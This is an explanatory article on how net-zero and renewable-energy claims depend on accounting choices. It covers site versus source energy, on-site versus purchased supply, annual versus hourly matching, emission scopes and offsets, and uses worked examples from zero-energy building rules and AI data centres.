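# What net-zero claims count: site, source and supply boundaries in building rules and in AI companies' emissions reports

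## What a net-zero claim has to specify

A net-zero claim compares what a building or company uses or emits over some period, usually a year, with what its owner sets against that, such as solar power from the roof, wind power bought under contract, or credits for planting trees. The owner can claim net zero if the second amount is at least as large as the first.

Building designers were using the idea of net zero by the mid-2000s, when the US Department of Energy had a goal of making zero-energy commercial buildings cost-effective by 2025. Companies now apply the term to their greenhouse gas emissions. They include operators of data centres, the buildings full of servers where AI developers train and run their systems.

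*Zero Energy Buildings* (Torcellini, Pless and colleagues, 2006), a study of seven low-energy American buildings, reported that the field lacked a common definition of zero energy, or even a common understanding of it. A later survey, *A Literature Review of Zero Energy Buildings (ZEB) Definitions*, found that researchers still disagreed about whether the zero should refer to energy, exergy (the part of energy that can do useful work), carbon dioxide or cost. Corporate claims also differ in what they balance. "100% renewable" refers to electricity, in megawatt-hours (MWh), while "net zero" usually refers to emissions, in tonnes of carbon dioxide. A company can be 100% renewable and still far from net zero, because electricity causes only part of its emissions.

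### Five choices in one subtraction

Written out, the claim is simple:

net result = (use or emissions counted) − (supply or credits allowed)

Anyone calculating a net-zero balance has to choose where to measure the energy, which supply to count, over what period to net use against supply, which emissions to include, and which credits to subtract. The first three choices determine the energy balance, and the last two apply once the owner converts energy into emissions.

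A hypothetical data centre uses 100,000 MWh of electricity in a year, on a grid that emits an average of 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. Its owner has a contract for 100,000 MWh a year from a wind farm in another region. The wind farm's output does not follow the servers' demand, so only 65,000 MWh of it matches the data centre's use hour by hour. The year's share of the emissions from making the servers is 12,000 tonnes.

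| What the owner counts | Result (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Electricity only, with the wind farm, netted over the year | 0 |
| Electricity only, with the wind farm, netted hour by hour | 14,000 |
| Electricity only, without the wind farm | 40,000 |
| Electricity and servers, with the wind farm, netted over the year | 12,000 |
| The same, less 12,000 tonnes of purchased credits | 0 |

The servers, the grid and the wind farm are the same in every row. The result is zero in two of the rows, and a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the owner left the servers out of the count or bought credits to cover them.

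### Site or source, on-site or off-site

Two of the five choices have confusingly similar names. "Site or source" is the choice of where the owner measures energy, and "on-site or off-site" is the choice of which supply the owner may count.

Site energy is the energy metered at the building. Source energy also includes losses at the power plant and in the pipes and wires, and engineers calculate it by multiplying site energy by a site-to-source factor. Torcellini and colleagues used American factors of 3.2 for electricity and 1.07 for natural gas. With these factors, a building that uses 100 MWh of electricity and 100 MWh of gas in a year has a site energy of 200 MWh and a source energy of 427 MWh. Its solar panels must produce 200 MWh to reach net-zero site energy but only about 133 MWh to reach net-zero source energy, because each exported unit of electricity is also multiplied by 3.2.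 Source accounting therefore sets an easier target for a gas-heated building, and building rules differ on which measure to use.

The supply boundary determines which renewable generation counts. It can stop at the edge of the roof or extend to a wind farm on another grid. Torcellini and colleagues preferred generation at the building and used the label "off-site" for zero-energy buildings that depend on purchased renewable energy. They reasoned that an owner who buys everything from a wind farm has little incentive to cut the building's energy use. *Net-Zero Energy Buildings* (Pless and Torcellini, 2010) still included purchased renewable energy in its grading system, because hospitals and grocery stores use more energy than they can generate on their own roofs and grounds.

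The choice of where to measure energy use is independent of the choice of which renewable power to count. An owner can measure at the source and count only the panels on the roof, or measure at the site and count a distant wind farm. "Source" here refers to where energy use is measured, not where the renewable power comes from.

### Which emissions belong to the company

Many companies sort their emissions by the rules of the GHG Protocol, an organisation that publishes standards for greenhouse gas accounting. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from things the company owns or controls, such as those from the diesel it burns in a data centre's backup generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, for instance at the gas plant that supplies the data centre. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions among the company's suppliers and customers, including those of the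 factory that made its chips. Under the organisation's Corporate Standard, companies must report Scopes 1 and 2 but can choose whether and how to report Scope 3.

That latitude matters for AI because many developers rent their computing. When a developer trains a model in a cloud company's data centre, the emissions from the electricity count in the cloud company's Scope 2 and the developer's Scope 3. The GHG Protocol does not regard this as double counting. Its definition, reprinted in the accounting firm Deloitte's *Glossary of Selected Terms*, covers only cases where two companies claim the same emissions in the same scope or one company reports them in several scopes. But a developer that rented all its machines and left out Scope 3 could publish a total that included almost none of the emissions from its computing.

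Embodied emissions come from making and transporting hardware and from constructing buildings. For a company that buys its servers, the emissions from producing them belong to Scope 3, so a claim limited to Scopes 1 and 2 omits those emissions.

### Two figures for the same electricity

Since 2015 the GHG Protocol has asked companies for two Scope 2 figures. Its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) defines the location-based method as assigning emissions by the average intensity of the grid where a company operates, and the market-based method as assigning them by the company's own purchasing decisions. Under these rules, the invented data centre correctly reports both a location-based figure of 40,000 tonnes and a market-based figure of zero.

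GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* notes that European sustainability reporting rules require both the location-based and market-based figures, while the international IFRS standard requires only the location-based one. IFRS also requires a company to disclose any contract information that readers need to understand its Scope 2 emissions.

One of the two main instruments companies use to lower the market-based figure is the energy certificate, a tradable record that a plant generated one MWh of clean power. A company that buys 500 certificates from a hydroelectric dam can count 500 MWh of its use as hydropower. Certificates bought separately from the power are called "unbundled". Whoever sells a certificate gives up the right to count that clean power. Under Pless and Torcellini's rules, an owner who sells the certificates from a building's solar panels can no longer count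 those panels towards zero without buying equivalent certificates back.

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy the output of a particular plant. Typically, a company agrees to buy the output of a wind farm for 15 years before the developer has built it. Such a contract may help to finance the wind farm, whereas a certificate from a dam that has run for fifty years probably changes little. A purchase has additionality if it brings about clean power or emission cuts that would not otherwise have happened. The market-based method does not require additionality, so either purchase can bring the market-based figure to zero. The Financial Reporting Council's *GHG Scope 2 Initial analysis* (2025) quotes UK government guidance recommending that companies report this figure beside the location-based one and state whether their renewable energy is additional, whether it is subsidised,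 and whether it comes directly or through a third party.

Certificates can also cause clean power to be counted twice. This happens when one company claims a wind farm's output through certificates while its neighbour reports a grid average that still includes the wind farm. Using a "residual mix", an average that leaves out whatever others have already claimed, avoids this. The GHG Protocol reports that in many places companies have no such figure or do not use it.

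### Time and place

Current rules allow annual netting, in which a company counts a year's total clean electricity supply against its total use that year, regardless of the hours when the electricity was generated or used. The GHG Protocol gives the example of a building in California whose owner matches electricity used at night with certificates from Texas generators that ran during the day. The Texas power could not have served the building at that moment, and probably could not have reached it at any time.

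Two stricter conditions would rule the example out. Hourly matching counts clean power only against electricity that the company uses in the same hour. Deliverability requires that the power could plausibly have reached the user over the grid. The GHG Protocol proposed both for the market-based figure, with exemptions from hourly matching for smaller organisations. Its consultation, from October 2025 to January 2026, drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. According to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, 22 percent of respondents strongly favoured hourly matching, as did 12 percent of the businesses among them. In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked its working group to develop several approaches to the market-based figure, so the proposal may change substantially before it becomes a rule.

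According to the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a UK charity that sets standards for corporate climate targets, its June 2026 net-zero standard requires companies to buy low-carbon electricity in the same system where they use it, from plants no more than 15 years old. Hourly matching remains optional, and companies that reach certain levels of it earn recognition. Wright (2026) reported in November, in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*, that major energy users will still have to disclose how closely their use and renewable generation match by the hour.

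### What may come off the total

An offset is a credit for emissions that someone avoided or removed elsewhere, which a company subtracts from its own total. A company that emits 1,000 tonnes from its generators might buy 1,000 credits from a project that captures landfill methane, and report zero. Offsets differ from energy certificates, which are measured in MWh and change only the emissions that a company attributes to its purchased electricity. Offsets are measured in tonnes, and a company can subtract them from any of its emissions, including those from diesel and chip manufacturing.

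How much a company may cancel in this way depends on the rule it follows. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond explains in *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0* that a company with a long-term net-zero target under that standard would neutralise its remaining emissions, for example with carbon removals. According to the firm, SBTi expects these remaining emissions to be 10% or less of the total in the net-zero year, 2050 or sooner. A company that cut nothing and bought credits for everything would not meet that test, although its emissions minus its credits would still equal zero.

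### How a data centre differs from an office

Architects and engineers developed the building rules through work on offices, schools, shops and visitor centres. Data centres differ from these buildings in ways that change which of the five choices matters most.

The most obvious difference is how much electricity a data centre uses. The Cambria office building in Ebensburg, Pennsylvania, one of seven buildings that Torcellini and colleagues studied, used 372 MWh a year. A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts, which is no longer unusual for AI, uses 876,000 MWh a year, as much as some 2,350 such offices. The researchers calculated that the Cambria office would need about 37,000 square feet of flat solar panels to reach zero, more than twice the area of its roof. At the same ratio, the data centre would need about eight square kilometres. Panels have improved since 2006, but the area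 would still be far larger than the building. A Harvard study estimated that the largest class of American data centres used between 68 and 99 million MWh over twelve months, according to Sustainability Online's *Data centres' electricity consumption rivals that of some US states* (2026). Operators on this scale depend on purchased supply, and the dispute is over which purchases should count.

An office is busiest in the daytime, when solar panels produce power, while a data centre's use is much steadier because its servers run through the night. The sun is down for about half the hours of the year, so solar panels without batteries cannot meet more than about half of a constant load hour by hour, even if they generate as much as the load uses over the year. Annual netting therefore hides a larger gap between hourly supply and use for a data centre than for an office with the same panels.

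Data centres run almost entirely on electricity. Torcellini and colleagues found that for all-electric buildings, zero at the site and zero at the source are equivalent, because one factor multiplies both sides of the balance. The choice between site and source, which matters a lot for a gas-heated building, therefore makes no difference for most data centres. It does matter where an operator burns gas in its own turbines, which also moves those emissions from Scope 2 to Scope 1.

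A net-zero claim that leaves out hardware manufacturing omits emissions that recur with each generation of chips, because operators replace servers every few years. An office building may stand for fifty years, and its construction emissions come only once.

### What companies claim

Few companies say that their AI computing is net zero today. More commonly, they say that they bought as much renewable electricity over a year as they used, and they usually present net zero as a target for a later date, such as 2030 or 2040. Some companies track more than the annual total. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google tracks its clean energy by the hour with time-stamped certificates.

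An annual renewable claim can be accurate without giving any information about the hour of generation, the grid it served, the chips or the credits. A company could add a boundary statement, a short text listing what the claim counts and what it leaves out. The question here is whether companies should have to attach one to any claim about the emissions of AI computing. The answer depends partly on how much the five choices change real claims, and partly on whether the purchases behind those claims lower emissions at all.

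## Site energy and source energy in zero-energy building rules

Torcellini and colleagues, who worked at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory and the US Department of Energy, tested how far a claim to zero depends on the unit in which the owner keeps the balance. They compared four definitions and applied them to seven low-energy buildings for which they had detailed monitoring data. Under all four, the building can stay connected to the grid, export its surplus and settle the balance over a year. Two of them are net-zero site energy and net-zero source energy. The other two set the balance in money and in emissions:

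- A building reaches net-zero energy cost if the utility pays the owner at least as much for exported energy over the year as the owner pays the utility.
- It reaches net-zero energy emissions if it produces at least as much emissions-free renewable energy as it uses from sources that cause emissions.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the four definitions

Anyone can check a site balance by reading the meters, and little outside the building affects it. The owner also has to offset each unit of gas with a full unit of solar electricity, which gives designers a strong reason to cut energy use. But a site balance counts gas and electricity equally, although American power plants at the time burned about three units of fuel for each unit of electricity they delivered.

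A source balance corrects for this, and Torcellini and colleagues thought it better represented a building's effect on the national energy system. It is also easier to achieve. But source energy can't be metered, so the result depends on the conversion factors the owner uses, and average factors don't reflect differences between regions or between hours of the day. An owner may also gain more from switching fuels than from saving energy.

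A cost balance is easy to read off the utility bills, and it gives owners a reason to limit their peak demand. But energy prices change, so a building could reach zero one year and miss it the next without any change in its performance. At BigHorn, a home improvement store in Colorado, natural gas prices varied by 40% over three years of monitoring. The definition would also stop working if many buildings met it, because the utility would still have to pay for its power lines and plants and would need to raise its fixed charges.

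An emissions balance, unlike the site and source balances, distinguishes clean fuels from dirty ones. The result depends heavily on the power supply. An all-electric building that buys only hydroelectric, nuclear or wind power is at zero under this definition, even without solar panels. Calculating emissions also requires conversion factors, so it has the same difficulties as calculating source energy.

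Most practitioners had settled on primary energy, another name for source energy, by the time of *A Literature Review of Zero Energy Buildings (ZEB) Definitions*. The review rejects cost as the measure because a building designed to reach zero at one year's prices might not stay there over its lifetime. It suggests keeping carbon dioxide for a separate definition, the zero emission building.

### Seven buildings, two measures

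The seven buildings were an office, two environmental centres, a visitor centre, a store, a laboratory test facility and a small science building at a museum. They used 25% to 68% less site energy than comparable buildings that only just met the energy code. Torcellini and colleagues converted each building's annual energy use, excluding any contribution from its solar panels, to source energy, using factors of 3.2 for electricity and 1.07 for natural gas. They then simulated how large a flat rooftop solar array each building would need.

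| Building | Site energy (MWh a year) | Source energy (MWh a year) | Solar for site zero (kW) | Solar for source zero (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oberlin (college environmental centre) | 118.8 | 380.2 | 120 | 120 |
| Zion (park visitor centre) | 91.6 | 293.1 | 73 | 73 |
| Cambria (office) | 372.1 | 1,190.7 | 415 | 415 |
| Chesapeake Bay Foundation (environmental centre) | 365.2 | 1,142.0 | 286 | 282 |
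| Thermal Test Facility (laboratory) | 83.5 | 192.5 | 62 | 45 |
| BigHorn (store) | 490.4 | 901.0 | 354 | 206 |
| Science House (museum) | 5.9 | 18.8 | 6 | 6 |

Oberlin, Zion, Cambria and the Science House are all-electric, so each needs the same size array under both measures. The Chesapeake Bay Foundation's building uses a little propane, so its two array sizes differ slightly. The Thermal Test Facility and BigHorn use gas for space and water heating, so their array sizes differ greatly.

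The Thermal Test Facility's two energy totals are enough to work out how much of each fuel it uses. If E is its electricity and G its gas, both in MWh:

E + G = 83.5

3.2E + 1.07G = 192.5

The facility's annual use works out to about 48 MWh of electricity and 35 MWh of gas. To reach site zero, its solar panels must produce 83.5 MWh a year, because each unit of solar power offsets one unit of electricity or gas. To reach source zero, they must produce 192.5 ÷ 3.2, or about 60 MWh. Of that, 48 MWh covers the electricity and only 12 MWh covers the gas, because under these factors one unit of exported solar power offsets about three units of gas. The facility burns the same amount of gas in both cases, but its owner can claim source zero with an array about 28% smaller.

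The same calculation for BigHorn gives about 314 MWh of gas, nearly two-thirds of the store's site energy. Choosing the source measure reduces the solar array the owner needs by 148 kW, or 42%.

Only the Science House had already reached site or source zero. It was tiny, and its solar panels could generate about 30% more energy than it used. The other single-storey buildings could reach zero with rooftop panels, but the two-storey buildings would have to cut their energy use further or put panels elsewhere.

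Zero cost was harder to reach than site or source zero. Oberlin used 79% less energy than a conventional building, but its bills were only 35% lower, because its utility also charged for the highest power the building drew. For zero cost, Oberlin would have needed a 430 kW array, 3.6 times the size required for site or source zero. That array would cover almost 40,000 square feet, while the building's footprint is 8,500. Zion came closest, needing 100 kW for zero cost and 73 kW for site or source zero. The 100 kW figure assumed that the building kept its peak demand low enough for a small-business tariff, and that the utility let export credits offset every charge on the bill.

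### Gas furnaces and heat pumps

A designer aiming for site zero has a reason to choose an electric heat pump, which moves heat into a building instead of generating it. Torcellini and colleagues gave heat pumps a coefficient of performance of 2 to 4, the units of heat delivered for each unit of electricity, while gas furnaces turned about 90% of their fuel's energy into heat. Oberlin's designers chose an all-electric ground-source heat pump partly because they were aiming for site zero.

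The researchers warned that source accounting might lead designers to use gas wherever they could, for boilers, hot water and dryers. To show how strong that incentive is, the table gives the solar output needed to balance 100 MWh of heat, calculated from the researchers' factors and efficiencies.

| Heating system | Energy used (MWh) | Solar for site zero (MWh) | Solar for source zero (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
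| Gas furnace, 90% efficient | 111 gas | 111 | 37 |
| Heat pump, coefficient 2 | 50 electricity | 50 | 50 |
| Heat pump, coefficient 3 | 33 electricity | 33 | 33 |
| Heat pump, coefficient 4 | 25 electricity | 25 | 25 |

The furnace needs a third as much solar power under source accounting as under site accounting. That is less than an inefficient heat pump needs but more than an efficient one, with the break-even at a coefficient of performance of about 2.7. There is still an incentive to burn gas, but it is weaker than the warning suggests. It is strongest where the alternative is a plain electric heater, which has a coefficient of 1.

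In *Establishing a Common Definition for Zero Energy Buildings* (2016), Peterson, Torcellini and colleagues defended the source measure by pointing out that power stations lose much of the heat from their fuel. They concluded that burning fossil fuel at the building is more efficient than burning it at a central plant. That is true when the alternative is electric resistance heating, but not when it is an efficient heat pump. At their source energy factor of 3.15 for electricity, a heat pump with a coefficient of performance of 3 delivers about 95 units of heat for every 100 units of fuel used to make its electricity, while a 90% efficient gas furnace delivers about 83 after counting the losses in supplying the gas.

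In *Implications of Weighting Methodologies on Energy Systems in Net Zero Energy Buildings*, Noris, Musall and colleagues simulated six buildings in Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Spain. They kept each building's heating and other energy needs fixed, varied the heating system and the conversion factors, and calculated the area of solar panels needed to reach zero. The gas boiler needed the most panels, even though many of the factors were source-energy factors. The heat pumps had coefficients of performance of 3.5 or more, which more than offset the national electricity factors of 2.5 to 2.7.

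Wood-fired boilers often needed the fewest panels, but this result depended heavily on the source-energy factor for biomass, which was 0 in Spain, 0.2 in Germany and 1 in Denmark. A Spanish owner could therefore burn any amount of wood without adding to the balance, while a Danish owner had to count all of it.

### Why the measures agree for all-electric buildings

Peterson and colleagues wrote the source balance, which the Department of Energy adopted in its 2015 definition, as a sum over every kind of energy that crosses the site boundary:

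source balance = Σ (delivered energy × its factor) − Σ (exported renewable energy × its factor)

The building reaches zero if the result is zero or less. In an all-electric building, imports and exports are both multiplied by 3.15, so the factor cancels and the condition is the same as for site energy. Peterson and colleagues gave exported solar power the full factor because it displaces electricity that the grid would otherwise supply.

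The two measures also differ when the owner burns fuel on site. In one of the paper's examples, a building with a gas-fired unit that supplies both heat and power buys 68,371 kWh of electricity and 3,042 therms of gas a year. It needs 105 kW of solar panels to reach site zero but only 66 kW to reach source zero. The rule gives no credit for exported electricity that the owner generated from fossil fuel.

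The effect is greater for a data centre with its own gas turbines. Suppose the turbines convert 40% of the gas's energy into electricity, so that supplying the servers with 100 MWh takes 250 MWh of gas. To balance that gas, the operator would need to export 250 MWh of solar power under site accounting, or about 87 MWh under source accounting with Peterson and colleagues' factors. If it bought the 100 MWh from the grid instead, it would need to export 100 MWh under either measure. Switching from the grid to gas turbines would therefore make source zero slightly easier to reach and site zero much harder.

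Site and source energy balances also differ for all-electric buildings if a rule weights imported and exported electricity differently. Noris and colleagues tested a German proposal that weighted exports at 2.8 and imports at 2.4. Under it, a building that imports 100 MWh a year would need to export about 86 MWh to reach net-zero source energy. With the two factors swapped, it would need to export about 117 MWh. A government might weight exports more heavily to encourage people to install panels, or imports more heavily to reflect the grid's costs of moving and storing surplus power.

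The factor may also change over the year. The same study applied monthly emission factors for the European grid. In 2010 these stayed between 342 and 378 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh. In a scenario for 2050 with a very clean grid, they ranged from 12 grams in May to 51 grams in February. An all-electric building that drew 1 MWh in February would have to export more than 4 MWh in May to offset the emissions. Few combinations of building and heating system could reach zero with the panels that fit on the roof.

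Another objection is that an energy balance ignores the quality of the energy. *A Literature Review of Zero Energy Buildings (ZEB) Definitions* reports an argument by Kilkis, who proposed balancing exergy, the part of energy that can do useful work. In his example, a building takes hot water from a district heating network and returns the same amount of energy as cooler water. The energy balance is zero, but the network has to burn more fuel to make up the lost temperature. A data centre could exploit the same weakness on a larger scale, since nearly all the electricity its servers use leaves the building as low-temperature heat. If a rule counted that heat unit for unit, most data centres would already be close to zero. Peterson and colleagues note that by the first law of thermodynamics every building is net zero, so a useful definition must specify which energy flows count. The only exports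 their definition counts are renewable.

### Which factor to use

The site-to-source factor is partly a matter of choice. *Source Energy and Emission Factors for Energy Use in Buildings (Revised)*, by Michael Deru and Paul Torcellini, includes the energy used to extract, process and deliver fuels in its factors. The original version gave national factors of 3.37 for electricity and 1.12 for gas, somewhat higher than those in the seven-building study. It also gave separate electricity factors for each state and for the three main American grids.

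Regional factors can differ considerably. In the Northwest, where dams supply much of the electricity, the factor is lower than the national average. Factors can also vary by hour, since a utility may run less efficient plants during its daytime peak than at night. California had already calculated hourly values for delivered energy in 16 zones, and Torcellini and colleagues wanted similar values for the whole country.

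National programmes instead use a single national ratio for each fuel. ENERGY STAR's *The Difference Between Source and Site Energy* explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs this energy-efficiency programme, does so to keep a building's score from depending on the efficiency of its utility. Peterson and colleagues gave the same reason, and added that grids are so interconnected that it is very hard to trace a particular building's electricity to its source.

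*New DOE Definition of Zero-Energy Buildings is a Base Hit* (2015), from the American energy research organisation RMI, called source energy an improvement on site energy but criticised the use of national averages to calculate it. With a single factor for the whole country, an owner in a region with clean power has no more reason to choose electricity over gas than an owner in a coal region. A national factor is a reasonable way to compare how well two owners run their buildings, but a poor guide to which fuel causes less pollution in a particular town.

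Source energy factors also go out of date. EPA's *Methodology for Incorporating Source Energy Use* (2007) set the factor for electricity at 3.340. The agency has since lowered it to 2.80, with 1.05 for gas. Phius, an American organisation that certifies very low-energy buildings, said its certification would use an even lower electricity factor of 1.80, based on an outlook for the grid in 2050 (White 2021, *U.S. Grid-Electricity Source Energy Factor for phius 2021*). It wanted to compare electricity with gas burned on site under the conditions a new building will face during its life.

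The Thermal Test Facility, with the same 48 MWh of electricity and 35 MWh of gas, illustrates the effect of these revisions. The Phius row uses the original study's gas factor.

| Factors from | Electricity | Gas | Solar for source zero (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2007 | 3.340 | 1.047 | 59 |
| Torcellini and colleagues | 3.2 | 1.07 | 60 |
| Peterson and colleagues | 3.15 | 1.09 | 61 |
| EPA, after the later cut | 2.80 | 1.05 | 62 |
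| White | 1.80 | 1.07 | 69 |

The site-zero figure is 83.5 MWh regardless of the source-energy factors. As power plants waste less fuel, the source figure gets closer to the site figure, and the advantage of gas heating shrinks. With an electricity factor of 1.80, a heat pump needs a coefficient of performance of only about 1.5 to match a gas furnace on source energy.

Emission factors also depend on place and time, and on whether the rate is average or marginal. An average rate divides a grid's emissions by its output. A marginal rate estimates how much emissions change when demand changes, and a long-run marginal rate also allows for the power plants that companies build or close as a result. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Best Practices for Determining Greenhouse Gas Emissions Factors for Building Technology Office* (2025) includes both average and long-run marginal rates.

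Torcellini and colleagues expected a building on a clean grid to need fewer panels for zero emissions. That is true of an all-electric building if the owner has to offset only the part of its supply that causes emissions. But a gas-heated building needs more panels on a cleaner grid if the rule credits exported solar power with the grid emissions it displaces. With the national factors in Noris and colleagues' study, an owner in Germany, where electricity caused 633 grams of emissions per kWh, could offset 1 MWh of gas by exporting about 0.4 MWh of solar power. An owner in Sweden, where the figure was 360 grams, would need to export about 0.7 MWh. With the 2050 factor for May, offsetting 1 MWh of gas would take about 20 MWh of exports.

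## On-site supply, purchased supply and annual netting in building rules

Conversion factors determine how much renewable energy a building needs to reach zero, but the owner also needs to know which renewable energy counts. Pless and Torcellini ranked the options, from cutting energy use to buying power generated elsewhere. They wanted owners to use all the cost-effective efficiency measures and on-site generation before turning to off-site supply. They graded net-zero energy buildings (NZEBs) from A to D by the lowest-ranked option each building needs.

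| Rank | Option | Examples | Class of a building that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut energy use | Insulation, daylighting, ground-source heat pumps | Required for every class |
| 1 | Generate on the building | Rooftop solar panels | NZEB:A |
| 2 | Generate elsewhere on the site | Solar panels over the car park, a wind turbine in an adjoining field | NZEB:B |
| 3 | Bring renewable fuel to the site | Wood chips, biodiesel, landfill gas | NZEB:C |
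| 4 | Buy renewable power generated elsewhere | Utility wind power, energy certificates | NZEB:D |

### Why purchased power comes last

Pless and Torcellini counted a technology as supply only if the owner could export and sell its output. They therefore treated daylight and the heat that a heat pump draws from the ground as reductions in a building's demand. They also classed gas-fired units that make both heat and power as demand reductions, because these only convert purchased fossil fuel into another form of energy.

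Rooftop panels rank above panels in a car park because the owner can count on the roof for as long as the building stands. Someone might later build on the car park or put up a building next door that shades it. Some places protect access to sunlight by law. For example, Boulder, Colorado, limits the shadow that new development may cast on existing buildings. Imported fuels rank lower because producing and transporting them takes energy and causes emissions, and growing them usually takes much more land than solar panels do.

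Pless and Torcellini ranked purchased power last because it gives owners little reason to save energy, but they presented no data on how owners behave. Their argument is weaker where clean power is expensive, since using less still saves money, and strongest where an owner can offset a wasteful building's energy use with cheap certificates. They considered it a stronger commitment for an organisation to persuade its power company to install wind turbines for it, and perhaps to pay for some of them, than to buy certificates from new plants.

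### Classes A to D

An office whose rooftop panels produce as much energy as it uses over a year is an NZEB:A. To illustrate the other classes, Pless and Torcellini gave the example of a building with solar panels in its car park, a wood-fired boiler and some purchased certificates. The building is an NZEB:B if the panels alone offset all its energy use, an NZEB:C if it needs both the panels and the wood, and an NZEB:D if it needs the certificates as well.

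The National Renewable Energy Laboratory has tracked its own office building, the Research Support Facility, against class B. The building has 220,000 square feet of floor space for 800 people and contains a small data centre. According to *Zero Energy Definition* (Torcellini, 2017), it uses about 7 kWh per square foot a year without the full data centre and about 10 kWh with it. The laboratory sized the solar panels for the higher figure, so the balance includes the servers.

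The class also limits which of the four definitions of zero a building can meet. An NZEB:D can reach zero for source energy or emissions, but not for site energy or cost. Buildings in any class can have difficulty reaching zero for source energy or emissions if they draw power when the grid is dirty and export it when the grid is clean.

The off-site classes let hospitals and grocery stores reach zero, but to claim class D, the owner must use on-site renewables as far as feasible, buy power from recently built plants, and keep buying it for as long as the claim stands. Even so, an NZEB:D may run largely on electricity from fossil fuels. Readers can tell from the letter that the claim depends on purchases, but not from the phrase "net-zero energy building" alone.

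### Who owns the certificates

An owner who sells the certificates from rooftop panels can no longer claim to use their renewable power, and developers often finance panels partly through such sales. The owner also loses the claim if the utility keeps the certificates to meet its legal quota of renewable power.

Peterson and colleagues noted that owners can give up certificates without giving them much thought, because many state and utility incentives, leases and power purchase agreements transfer them. They called it "double-dipping" to claim the power after giving up its certificates, and noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has ruled on such claims.

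Pless and Torcellini let owners who sell their renewable certificates buy equivalent ones back. An office that sells its solar certificates and buys the same number of wind certificates every year can therefore remain an NZEB:A, although the only renewable power it can claim in the certificate market comes from a distant wind farm. The rule prevents double counting, but it weakens the link between a building's class and where its clean power comes from.

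### The 2015 US definition

The US Department of Energy's 2015 definition of a zero energy building covers only energy-efficient buildings and counts only on-site generation. The renewable energy exported from the site must at least equal the energy delivered to it, with both measured as source energy.

Peterson and colleagues gave the example of a building that takes 364,795 kWh of electricity and 2,999 therms of gas (about 88,000 kWh) a year. With source factors of 3.15 for electricity and 1.09 for gas, that is about 1,245 MWh of source energy. To reach source zero, the owner would have to export 395 MWh of solar power a year (1,245 ÷ 3.15), which would take 263 kW of panels if each kilowatt produces 1,500 kWh a year. Site zero would take 302 kW.

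The figures must come from at least 12 consecutive months of metering. An owner whose building is zero energy only in a model can state an intention to reach zero, but cannot yet call the building zero energy.

Suppose the same building has room for only 200 kW of panels. These would export 300 MWh of electricity, worth 945 MWh of source energy, and leave a shortfall of 300 MWh of source energy, or about 95 MWh of electricity. The owner could not call it a zero energy building, but could buy renewable energy certificates and use a separate label, REC-ZEB. If each certificate counts the same as one exported MWh, 96 would be enough. The US National Institutes of Health bulletin *2015 Definition for Zero Energy Building (ZEB)* (2016) explains that this label lets energy-intensive laboratories meet federal targets.

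The separate label reflects a disagreement among the experts the project team interviewed. More than 95% would have allowed all on-site renewable systems, while 60% would have let purchased certificates offset imported energy.

The definition also has versions for campuses, communities and portfolios. A portfolio is a set of sites, possibly far apart, with one owner or tenant. A company that could not bring a building to net zero on its own plot could therefore count a solar farm on land it owned elsewhere, if the claim covered the whole portfolio.

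### ASHRAE's limits on off-site power

ASHRAE, a professional society for heating and cooling engineers, published its first standard for zero net energy and zero net carbon buildings in 2023. ASHRAE describes *Standard 228-2023* as a source-energy method with allowances for sites that cannot produce enough renewable energy. Retrofit Magazine reports that ASHRAE has kept the standard's committee in place, so anyone can propose changes at any time.

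The standard puts a cap on purchased supply. A member of the committee that wrote it explained on BuildingGreen, a website on sustainable building, that the aim was to stop "bad" buildings from simply buying their way to net zero. A hospital in one warm, humid climate zone can procure up to 115 kWh per square foot a year, and a block of more than five flats in another zone up to 30 kWh. Other conditions apply to the purchases:

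- Someone must retire the certificates, which takes them off the market, and the grid's emission factor must not include the same power.
- An owner who buys power directly must own the land on which the plant stands, use a community facility, or sign a contract for at least 15 years.
- The plant must be able to deliver power to the building through a direct connection, the local utility or the regional grid.
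- The owner must discount the purchased energy by 5% to 25%, with the largest discounts for the oldest plants.

An example in the online discussion *ASHRAE Net Zero Standard now open for public comment* (2021) shows how the 2021 draft's cap and discount work together. An all-electric school of 100,000 square feet uses 600 MWh a year, which is 1,800 MWh of source energy at a factor of 3. Its panels supply 500 MWh, or 1,500 MWh at source, so it is 300 MWh short. Energy contracted from a distant solar farm is discounted by 25%, so the school must buy 300 ÷ 0.75, or 400 MWh. The cap of 25 kWh per square foot allows it 2,500 MWh. Without any panels, the school would need 2,400 MWh and would still qualify, but using 5% more energy would put it over the cap.

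Jacob Knowles, a participant in the discussion, objected that the cap treats identical buildings differently. The draft let an office in a cold climate zone buy up to 24 kWh of source energy per square foot. With New England's source-energy factor of 2.77, an all-electric office without panels could use about 8.7 kWh of electricity per square foot, while the Northwest's factor of 1.93 would allow about 12.4 kWh. Knowles preferred to limit the building's own energy use and then let the owner buy as much renewable power as the building needed. A committee member replied that the committee had considered such a limit but feared that designers would manipulate their energy models, and had settled on a compromise. Knowles also wanted the standard to accept contracts with plants on other grids, arguing that cutting emissions has the same effect on the climate wherever it happens. That argument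 only holds if the distant contract actually reduces emissions.

ASHRAE's Standard 90.1, a model energy code for commercial buildings, requires some renewable supply but does not aim for net zero. It is binding only where a government adopts it. An ASHRAE addendum (2024) required solar panels or other on-site equipment with a capacity of 0.5 watts per square foot, counting at most the three largest floors. ASHRAE's *Addendum aq* (2025) raised this to 0.75 watts. Because the requirement depends on floor area, an office and a server hall of the same size need the same capacity, however much electricity the servers use.

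The 2024 addendum lets any owner use a community renewable plant in the same utility's territory if the plant is in the same or an adjacent county or within 60 miles. Owners can use other off-site plants only if the building gets little sun, has a heavily shaded roof, or has more than 80% of its roof covered by equipment and other features. They must then sign a contract for at least ten years, and the plant must be able to deliver power to the building. Owners can buy certificates on their own only if they show the code official that nothing else will work, and they must buy three times the amount.

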